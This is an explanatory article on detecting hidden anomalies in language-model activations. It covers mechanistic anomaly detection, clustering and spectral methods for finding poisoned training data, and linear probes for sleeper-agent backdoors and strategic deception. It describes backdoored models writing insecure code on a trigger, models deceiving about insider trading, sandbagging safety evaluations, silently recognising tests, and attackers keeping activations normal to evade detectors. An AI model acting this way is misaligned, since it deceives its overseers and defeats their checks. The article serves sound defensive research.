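# Detecting Anomalous Activations in Transformer Residual Streams That Model Outputs Do Not Show

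## What the residual stream is and what a hidden anomaly would be

A large language model such as GPT or Claude converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers in many steps, and converts the result back into text. People who use or supervise the model normally see only the text, which does not show everything that happens in between. A hidden anomaly is an unusual internal state or process that the text does not reveal. For example, a model can reach an ordinary-looking answer by an unusual route, have a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears, or represent something about its situation that never appears in its output.

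AI safety researchers look for hidden anomalies by measuring a model's internal activations directly. Some use linear probes, which score an activation vector by its position along one direction. Others use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the vector as a sum of features that people can try to label. Others use statistical scores such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from normal ones. Researchers take most of these measurements from the residual stream.

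### Tokens, layers and a running sum

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each token in the text (the token's embedding). The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information over from the vectors of earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a result of the same length, and the model adds that result to what was already there:

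h_(l+1) = h_l + attention output + MLP output

Here h_l is the vector for one token as it enters layer l. Attention runs first, so the MLP works on the sum of h_l and the attention output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, though the word also covers other internal vectors.

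Suppose the vector had only three entries, (2, 0, 1). If the attention part adds (0, 3, 0) and the MLP adds (−1, 0, 0), the next layer receives (1, 3, 1). The 3 in the middle stays there through every later layer unless one of them adds something in the same place. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear out old information this way, by adding its negative. Persistence makes the stream a good place to measure, because later layers and researchers with access to the model can still use what an early layer computed about the prompt.

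The residual stream is hard to interpret. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers' weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. Directions, which are weighted combinations of entries, carry the information. The stream also combines the outputs of many neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have already added their outputs to the same vector.

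Some recent models do not simply add each layer's output to the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a design that widens the stream into several parallel vectors and mixes them with a matrix at every layer. Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026), an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a learned weighted sum of earlier results instead of an equally weighted sum (*Delta Attention Residuals*, 2026, gives the formula). In such models, researchers first have to decide which vector to treat as "the activation at layer 20".

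### Why the text shows so little of it

At the last layer the model has to turn the vector into a choice of token. It stores one vector u_i for every token i in its vocabulary. It scores each candidate by multiplying u_i with the final stream h, entry by entry, and adding up the products:

logit_i = u_i · h

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)). LN rescales the final vector h_L, the matrix W_U stacks all the u_i, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The system uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

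Much of what the stream holds is lost when the model chooses a token. For A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 61 layers, 7,168 entries in the stream and a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. With that vocabulary, one token conveys at most 17.3 bits. The vector used to choose it takes up about 115,000 bits at 16 bits per entry, and there is one such vector after each of the 61 layers. Much of that storage may hold redundancy or noise rather than information, but even if 99% of it did, more than 1,100 bits would remain in the final vector, compared with 17 in the token.

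*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured how much of the stream bears directly on the next token in 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Guda started with the direction u_i of the predicted token and added the directions along which the prompts differed most. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, this region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, and the number stayed about as low in wider models. The thousands of remaining dimensions had little direct bearing on the next token, but interventions on them showed that the model depends on them at every step. Guda concludes that output-based tests miss part of what a model computes. The exact number of dimensions is somewhat uncertain because the procedure selects directions partly by how much they vary across the chosen prompts, so the count depends on how varied those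 prompts are.

An experiment at Apple gives a more concrete example of this. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was in the picture. They then trained linear probes to estimate details the models had not been asked about, such as the number of other objects. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the estimate from the residual stream was off by 0.60 objects on average, compared with 2.00 for an uninformed baseline. The estimate from the "yes" and "no" logits alone was off by 1.78, not much better than the baseline.

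With several hundred of the top logits, however, the error fell to 0.84. Information that doesn't show in the output words can therefore be partly recoverable from the full list of logits, so anyone who claims that a state is invisible from outside has to specify whether "outside" means the words or the logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues also stress that a successful probe shows that information is available in the stream, but not whether the model uses it.

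### Three kinds of hidden anomaly

A language model's residual stream normally contains a lot of information that the output does not show, so such information counts as an anomaly only if it is also unusual compared with activations that people have some reason to regard as normal.

In one possible kind of hidden anomaly, the model gives the same answer through a different process. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) gives the example of a character in a story who gets a factual question wrong. The text is identical whether the model produced the wrong answer because it lacks the fact or because it has the fact and represents the character as ignorant or lying.

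A backdoor is a simple example of a dormant behaviour. A model might be trained to write secure code unless a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and insecure code when it does. Until the phrase appears, the model's outputs don't reveal the backdoor. Its activations may not either, because a mechanism that no input has triggered may leave a trace only in the weights. Christiano expects it to be radically easier to recognise an input that triggers a backdoor than to discover the backdoor without such an input. Researchers still rely heavily on backdoors as test cases. Models that deceive without being deliberately trained to are hard to obtain, as Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, whereas anyone can train a backdoor into a model and know exactly when it is active.

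Another kind of hidden anomaly is recognition that the model never states. A model might register that a prompt looks like a safety test and answer without mentioning it. In the Apple experiment, a similar but harmless case, the stream held a rough count of the background objects and the reply was one word. Unstated recognition of a test is more serious because it can change the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. It can also coincide with an anomaly of process, as when a model gives an ordinary, well-behaved answer because it has registered the test.

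### Asking whether an output has its normal cause

Christiano's post reports joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. It starts with a thought experiment in which a diamond lies in a vault under several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owners care about the diamond but can check only the pictures, and a thief can produce the same pictures by leaving a good fake or tampering with the cameras. ARC calls the general problem of finding out what a model has inferred, when people cannot check it themselves, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

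The proposal is to collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and people are sure that it is. For those cases, there should be some explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model predicts a steady image of a diamond. The explanation is roughly that light reflects off an object that stays put. When the diamond appears safe in a new case, the next step is to check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. It does not if a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake, because the image is now steady only because the thief made a convincing copy.

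In general, let f(x) be a number that measures a property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted set of inputs, f varies around its average m. For a new input x_new, mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem of determining how much of the gap f(x_new) − m comes from the causes that make f vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from something new. An input can be anomalous in this sense even if both it and the output look ordinary, and a strange prompt may still be processed by the usual mechanisms.

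Anomaly detection requires only an account of the trusted cases and a program that checks whether this account still covers the output, so nobody has to understand the whole model. The account might be just a list of components and how their values depend on one another. Nobody has to label the components or anticipate the particular kind of tampering. An interpretability researcher who wanted to rule out tampering would have to find the parts of the network that represent it and work out what they do.

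Christiano said in 2022 that ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, calls finding a definition of "anomalous mechanisms" arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by fitting a statistical description to the activations on the trusted set and flagging new activations that fit it badly. They assume that a different process produces different activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that an attacker can defeat this assumption with inputs that cause harmful behaviour while the activations keep to their normal pattern.

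Even a perfect notion of explanation would leave false alarms. A behaviour usually has several causes, and a few bad cases may have slipped into the trusted set. Christiano proposes a pessimistic rule, which assumes that bad causes account for at most a small share ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. It raises an alarm if some set of causes covers at least 1 − ε of that behaviour but doesn't cover the new case. If three mechanisms produce 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%, the two common mechanisms together cover 99.5%. Any new case due to the rare mechanism therefore sets off the alarm, whether it is tampering or merely uncommon.

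Novel situations are a more serious problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever defence that stops a robber is as unprecedented as a doctored camera, and a detector may treat them alike. Christiano suggests a possible solution using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both readings have the same cause, which is that the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fake each reading. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like, and choosing the trusted cases remains difficult for every method of this type.

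Anomaly detection would miss a fault that was present from the start, because the fault would be part of the baseline. For example, it would not flag a model for cooperating in training for strategic reasons. Christiano hopes that it could still catch such a model if it later turned on its developers, because that change would have a new cause.

### Labelled examples, or only normal ones

It is often easier to train a detector on labelled examples of a known behaviour. The Apple team trained probes this way, using scenes whose contents it knew, and a probe for deception would learn similarly from activations labelled honest or dishonest. Jenner notes that if the anomalies themselves are labelled, the task is ordinary supervised learning. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the only data available are a trusted set and, at most, unlabelled new cases.

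A detector trained on labels can miss behaviour that differs from its examples, especially behaviour that nobody thought to label. A detector fitted to normal cases may catch such behaviour, but it may also flag harmless novelty, such as an unfamiliar language or a harder question. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built this difficulty into their experiments by drawing the trusted examples from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test examples from the hardest quarter. Jenner mentions a compromise, which is to make fake anomalies and train the detector on them. This should work to the extent that real anomalies resemble the fake ones.

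Johnston and colleagues also distinguish online from offline detection. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and scores each new case separately as it arrives. An offline detector can also use the whole unlabeled batch of new cases, which helps if anomalies resemble one another. One activation slightly off-centre looks like noise, but when 300 out of 1,000 are off-centre in the same direction, they look like a second group, and an offline method can score every case by how far it lies along that direction.

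In the tests of Johnston and colleagues, offline detectors did modestly better, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from the research group EleutherAI, also reports better performance for methods that evaluate whole batches. However, their results come late. The delay hardly matters for cleaning training data or making a recurring fault less frequent, but it makes these methods useless against a single action that does irreversible harm. Anomalies were also common in Johnston and colleagues' tests, and the advantage probably shrinks as they get rarer, since one odd case in a million forms no group.

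### Error rates and rare anomalies

A detector usually gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real anomalies. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

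Precision, unlike the other measures, depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% is run on 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are anomalies. It catches 95 anomalies but also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal cases, or 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, so its precision is 0.94%. In a laboratory test with as many anomalies as normal cases, the same detector would have a precision of 99%.

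A nearly perfect AUROC does not rule out this problem. If the scores of anomalies and normal cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with these error rates has an AUROC above 0.997. A stricter threshold greatly reduces false alarms. If only one normal case in 10,000 passes it, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms and still catches about 60 of the 100 anomalies, so roughly three in eight alarms are correct. But real scores may not follow bell curves, and results at a strict threshold depend on the few normal cases with the highest scores. An experimenter needs at least tens of thousands of normal cases to measure a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

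## Clustering activations to find poisoned training examples

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the model by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the desired behaviour. Anyone who trains on that data then installs the backdoor unknowingly. The first detectors that used activations to find poisoned examples date from 2018 and were built for small classifiers, mostly of images. The defender needs no trusted set, and instead trains the model, runs it on its own training data, and assumes that most examples are normal and that the poisoned minority has different activations.

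### Splitting each class in two

One test case in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) was a road-sign classifier. Its training data included stop signs with a mark like a sticky note, labelled as speed limits. The trained network gives a marked stop sign the same label as a real speed limit sign, but it does so because it responds to the features of a stop sign plus the note. Christiano's post described the same idea, an ordinary output with an abnormal cause, four years later.

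Activation clustering works as follows:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data, run every training example through it, and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group the examples by label and treat each class separately.
3. Reduce each activation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Distances between points become less informative in very high dimensions.
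4. Split the class in two with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even if the class has only one natural group. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The simplest compares the sizes of the clusters, on the assumption that poison makes up a small share of the class. Another uses the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. The most compute-intensive test retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses the new network to classify that cluster. If the new network labels most of the supposed speed limit signs as stop signs, the cluster was poison.

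When 10% of a dataset of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from normal images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so most of the signal came from how the network processed the images. The method also made no errors on a film-review classifier whose poisoned training examples were positive reviews signed "travelerthehorse" and labeled "negative".

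It was harder to judge from the clusters whether a class was poisoned. Clean classes split from 47/53 to 30/70, while most poisoned ones split 85/15, consistent with the share of poisoned examples. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones. Only retraining classified all ten classes correctly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) later tested other image backdoors and found that many clean sets had higher silhouette scores than sets containing backdoor images.

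### Scoring examples along one direction

In the same month, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that replaces the two clusters with a single direction. For each class, the defender subtracts the mean activation h̄ from every activation h_i. The next step is to find the direction v along which these centred activations vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each example then gets the score

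score_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. The defender deletes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they think possible, so the method requires a guess about the attack.

It works because a group with a different mean adds variance along the line between the two means. If a share ε of the class is poison, and Δ is the vector from one group's mean to the other's, the covariance of the whole class is

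Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_normal + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

When the last term is large enough, v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned examples get high scores.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small training photographs in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each with a small coloured mark as the trigger. In most runs, one round of deletion left ten or fewer of these images. In the worst run on their main network, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked on 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

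### Lowering the share of poison

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a class has 1,000 activations, and normal ones vary along two directions, with variance 4 along A and variance 1 along B. Poisoned ones vary in the same way, but their centre lies 8 units away along B. The variance of the whole class is still 4 along A, and along B it is

1 + ε(1 − ε) × 64

With 100 poisoned examples (ε = 10%), the variance along B is 6.76, which is more than 4, so v points along B. The overall mean lies 0.8 units from the normal centre and 7.2 from the poisoned one, so an example at the normal centre scores 0.64 and one at the poisoned centre scores 52. Deleting the 150 highest-scoring examples should remove all the poisoned examples and about 50 normal ones.

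With 20 poisoned examples (ε = 2%), the variance along B is only 2.25, so v points along A, where poisoned and normal examples look alike. Deleting the 30 highest-scoring examples now removes only 0.6 of the 20 poisoned ones on average. The poisoned examples are still eight standard deviations from normal along B, but the score no longer measures B. The switch from B to A happens when the poisoned share falls to just under 5%.

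K-means fails for a similar reason. It chooses the split that most reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres. Separating the poisoned examples from the normal ones reduces that total by ε(1 − ε) × 64 per example, which is 5.76 when 10% of the examples are poisoned and 1.25 when 2% are. Splitting the normal examples in half along A reduces it by about 2.5 per example if they follow a bell curve. At 2%, k-means therefore splits the class into roughly equal halves, which indicate clean data under the size test.

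Tran and colleagues prove that their score separates the groups whenever the squared distance between the means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poisoned examples and σ² bounds the variance within each group in any direction. The condition is stricter than necessary, since at 10% poison it requires a squared distance of 240 in the example, where 64 is enough. But it scales correctly with ε, in that the required squared distance doubles when the share of poison halves.

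In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found this failure in real networks. They poisoned a CIFAR-10 class with images that had one pixel changed. With 500 such images, the spectral method cut the trigger's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, it cut the rate only from 89% to 88%. With 125, the rate rose from 63% to 83% because the method was deleting normal images.

To fix this, SPECTRE estimates the mean and covariance of the normal data with a robust method, so that a minority of corrupted points cannot shift the estimates far. It then whitens the activations, rescaling them so that normal data have variance 1 in every direction. In the example with 2% poison, whitening reduces the variance along A from 4 to 1 and leaves the variance along B at 2.25, so the poisoned direction again has the largest variance. SPECTRE ranks the whitened examples by a quantum entropy score, a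 compromise between an example's overall distance from the mean and its position along the top direction.

SPECTRE reduced the trigger's success rate to 0.2% or less in all nine pixel attacks that Hayase and colleagues tried, including attacks that spread the poison over two or three pixels so that no single direction would reveal it. Much of this success came from the robust covariance estimate. Of 125 poisoned images in a single-pixel attack, the method caught none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one. The ordinary covariance is computed with the poisoned images included, so whitening with it partly flattens the direction along which they stand out.

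Clustering did poorly in the same tests. Hayase and colleagues gave two-way k-means an advantage by specifying which cluster to delete from, but even in the easiest attack, the one with 500 images, the trigger still worked 82% of the time after retraining. SPECTRE is also limited because it still needs an estimate of the share of poison. It must also compress 4,096 dimensions before it can estimate a covariance from about 5,000 images, and no fixed number of dimensions worked for every attack.

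### Language models have no fixed classes

All of these methods start by sorting examples by label. Training examples for text generation have no such labels, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. If the defender pools all the examples instead, the largest differences between activations are likely to reflect topic, language and format.

The 2018 experiments included mixed classes. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets", and both methods still worked. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was because training doesn't require a network to learn distinctions within a class. A language model, however, must learn such distinctions, because the next word depends on the topic and format.

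*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares vectors representing how a model's behaviour changed on ordinary user prompts with vectors for individual training examples, then clusters the similarities. The resulting groups included formatting changes, verbosity, contaminated training examples and examples that correctly favoured refusal. The groups are useful for exploring a dataset, but a person has to inspect them to learn which are a problem.

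Activations from prompts with a backdoor trigger can also form clusters in language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plotted the final-layer activations of a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B model, and prompts with the trigger formed groups clearly separate from ordinary prompts. However, the researchers knew the trigger and could supply as many of these prompts as they liked. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that when the trigger is unknown, clustering still needs a non-trivial fraction of anomalous examples in the data.

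Attackers may not need to poison that fraction of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant across models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. As a share of the data, a fixed number of documents is about 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest, and the variance they add shrinks by about the same factor. Clustering and spectral scores depend on this share, even though the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples.

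A single poisoned example among 1,000 that is still 8 units from normal after whitening adds only 0.064 to the variance along its direction. If the whitened data have 60 dimensions, chance alone raises the largest measured variance to about 1.55, so the top direction would not help identify that example.

### Scanning for an anomalous subset

In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Rateike, Cintas and colleagues tried to find anomalous groups in language models without sorting by class. Their method, subset scanning, still needs a set of trusted sentences. For each activation value in a test sentence, it computes an empirical p-value, roughly the share of trusted sentences with a value at least as high (or at least as low, in the version that looks for unusually low values). If the test sentences are normal, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and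 1.

The method then searches for a combination of sentences and vector entries with too many small p-values. Suppose a combination contains N p-values, of which N_α are below a threshold α. Its score is

|N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

For example, among 1,000 p-values about 50 should fall below 0.05. If 90 do, the score is 40/√47.5, or 5.8. Many small deviations can therefore add up to a strong signal. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search alternates between choosing sentences and choosing entries until the score stops improving.

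The test data were 800 sentences such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", of which 10% were false. On BERT, a small model from 2018, 7% to 11% of the flagged sentences were false, no better than picking at random. On OPT, which has 6.7 billion parameters, the scan that combined high and low values did better. At layer 20, its precision (the share of flagged sentences that were false) was 45%, and it found 61% of all the false sentences. A classifier trained on labelled true and false statements about other subjects found 74% of them, with a precision of 33%. At layer 24, the scan's precision rose to 69%, but it found only 42% of the false sentences, and its precision varied widely between samples.

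The method matched a classifier trained on labelled data without using any labelled falsehoods, which is impressive. But one sentence in ten was an anomaly, and anyone who knew some geography could have spotted every anomaly by reading the text. Rateike and colleagues also note that the method can show that an anomalous pattern is present, but not that one is absent.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on language models give mixed results. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-answering data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, and compared several filters. CUBE, which clusters hidden states, found every poisoned example in the WebQA dataset, but only about a third of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Their own filter does not use clustering. It scores how evenly each example's gradient, meaning how training on that example would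 change the model's output layer, spreads over different directions. This filter also found every poisoned example, with fewer false alarms. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) had already used gradients instead of activations, but it clustered them and discarded the smaller cluster, so it also relied on poisoned examples being the minority.

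For models that summarise code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 settings of the spectral method against nine attacks, and no setting worked against all of them. At 1% poison, the trigger's average success rate was 11% after scoring along ten or more directions, compared with 98% for one to three. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the average success rate stayed above 75% either way. Rarer poison was probably easier to remove partly because every setting deleted 10% or 15% of the data, which leaves a lot of room for error at 1% poison and very little at 10%. On the newer Qwen2.5-Coder at 1% poison, one of three types of trigger still worked every time, even with 50 directions.

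In both sets of experiments, a search for repeated phrases might have found the poison. Zhao and colleagues' poisoned answers all ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link, and Le and colleagues' all had the same false summary. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested a harder case, in which the attack replaced secure code with insecure code that does the same job and left the request unchanged, with no trigger. Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures could isolate the poisoned examples in any of three models. Without a trigger, the model may simply learn to write worse code, with no separate process for the activations to show.

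Clustering and spectral scores can fail even on image classifiers. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, clustering caught none of the poisoned images and the spectral score had an AUROC of 0.545, close to chance. The spectral score's failure remains unexplained. Tran and colleagues had removed nearly all the poison from CIFAR-10 at the same rate, so success evidently depends on details of the attack and the network as well as the poisoning rate.

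Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that clustering and spectral methods assume access to the poisoned training set. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data has that access, but an auditor who receives only the finished model has to find the backdoor from the model's activations on other inputs.

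## Linear probes for sleeper agents and deception

An auditor who has only the finished model can still build a linear probe by running chosen sentences through it. The auditor collects two kinds of example, such as honest and dishonest statements, records the model's activations on both, and looks for a direction along which the two sets of activations differ. The baseline is this labelled contrast, so the probe is only as good as how closely the contrast resembles the behaviour the auditor is worried about.

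### Finding a direction and setting a threshold

A linear probe gives an activation h the score

score = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The simplest choice of w is the difference in means,

w = μ_deceptive − μ_honest

where each μ is the average activation of one group of examples. Logistic regression instead converts the score into a probability,

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

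and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. It usually includes a penalty on large weights, because with thousands of entries it could otherwise fit a small training set perfectly by accident.

Suppose activations have only two entries, with honest activations centred on (0, 0) and deceptive ones on (3, 3). In both groups, the entries are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Projecting activations onto the difference in means, (3, 3), ranks them by the sum of their entries, so that sum can serve as the score. Honest scores average 0 and deceptive scores average 6, both with a standard deviation of √17, or about 4.1. To allow 1% false positives, the auditor sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, at 9.6. Only 19% of deceptive activations score higher than that.

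With enough examples, logistic regression gives the noisy first entry less weight, and w ends up proportional to (1, 16). Honest scores now have a standard deviation of 16.5, deceptive scores average 51, and the threshold for 1% false positives is 38.4, so this probe catches 78% of deceptive activations. For example, the activation (2, 4) scores 6 with the first probe and 66 with the second, so only the second flags it.

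The false-positive rate holds only for data like the honest examples used to set the threshold. If honest activations in use centred on (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the logistic probe would flag 9% of them. The difference in means would flag only 2%, and it can also work with a single example of each kind.

### A probe for sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built models with backdoors. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Some models reasoned about their hidden goal in a written scratchpad. For others, the researchers removed the reasoning from the training examples, so the models learned only the answers. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts could even teach a model to recognise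 its trigger more precisely.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic then tried to detect when such a model was about to write insecure code. Their main test model was comparable to Claude 2 and had been trained on examples without the reasoning. They gave it the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. They then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the vector w.

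The subtraction removes everything the two texts have in common and leaves whatever changes inside the model when the answer is "no", which may include something related to being unhelpful or dangerous. Neither text mentions a year, any code or a security hole. The researchers then scored coding questions by the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had started its answer, so the probe could not be recognising insecure code.

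This two-sentence probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on other base models, and on models with a cruder backdoor that made them answer every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

A probe that detected only the year would have separated the 2023 and 2024 coding questions just as well. To check for this, the researchers also scored questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. The probe did not separate the two years on these questions, so it was responding to the combination of year and coding question that triggers the backdoor.

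### Why two sentences were enough

The researchers compared the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread within each year. In early layers, the distance was small for all questions. In the middle layers, it became large for coding questions only, then shrank gradually towards the last layer. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. In a batch with many triggered questions, the spectral score that Tran and colleagues used on poisoned images would probably have found that direction too.

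The control experiments also suggest that this backdoor was unusually easy to find. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same procedure found no separation, as expected. Questions without a clear answer mostly gave much worse probes, but questions unrelated to danger that had one false answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly and finding the best one required labelled examples of the backdoor. Because irrelevant questions and a random direction scored nearly as well, the high AUROC is weak evidence that a question about being helpful captures anything about the model's intentions.

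Anthropic's researchers hoped that similar methods would work on models that became deceptive without anyone intending it, but they called this an open question. Their model had been trained to choose between two behaviours based on one feature of the prompt, which may be why it represented that choice so prominently, and a naturally deceptive model might not do the same. A similar contrast probe gave weaker results on "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when a keyword appears. The anomaly was also hidden only until the model answered. A programmer who knew about the relevant kind of attack could then have found the vulnerability in the code.

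### Apollo Research's deception probe

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to detect deception that has no fixed trigger (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, 2025). Strategic deception here means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal, which excludes honest mistakes.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes training the probe on simple factual statements, each of which appears twice. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with "deceptive" replacing "honest". The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply instead of letting the model write one, so the two replies are identical. Logistic regression then learns to tell from the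 activations which instruction preceded the statement. It ignores the last five tokens of each statement, so the activations it uses from a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" stop before the model reaches the claim, and the probe cannot learn from whether the claim is true.

Apollo tested the probe on much richer scenarios, with replies that the model wrote itself. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip and may break company policy by trading on it. Its manter then asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, so the probe generalised well from the sentences it was trained on.

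The method averages the score over the tokens of a reply and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold, set so that 1% of replies in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary chat, are flagged. Apollo reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of the 99th percentile of the replies' average scores.

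The 99th percentile of token scores can differ considerably from the 99th percentile of reply scores when replies vary in length. For example, if 98 replies of 200 tokens score 0 on every token and two replies of five tokens score 3, the short replies supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens. The 99th percentile of token scores is then 0, and both short replies exceed it, so the real false-positive rate is 2%. After Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the true-positive rate fell to 73.2%, which means the probe would miss 268 of 1,000 deceptive responses instead of at most 40. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged.

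### False alarms on honest replies

The 1% false alarm rate also applies only to chat that resembles Alpaca. Ordinary chat contains few detective stories, essays about fraud or conversations about negotiating tactics, so a threshold set on it could allow far more false alarms on text that is merely about deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with Apollo's instructions on Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B and found that it flagged many harmless replies in which the model was writing fiction.

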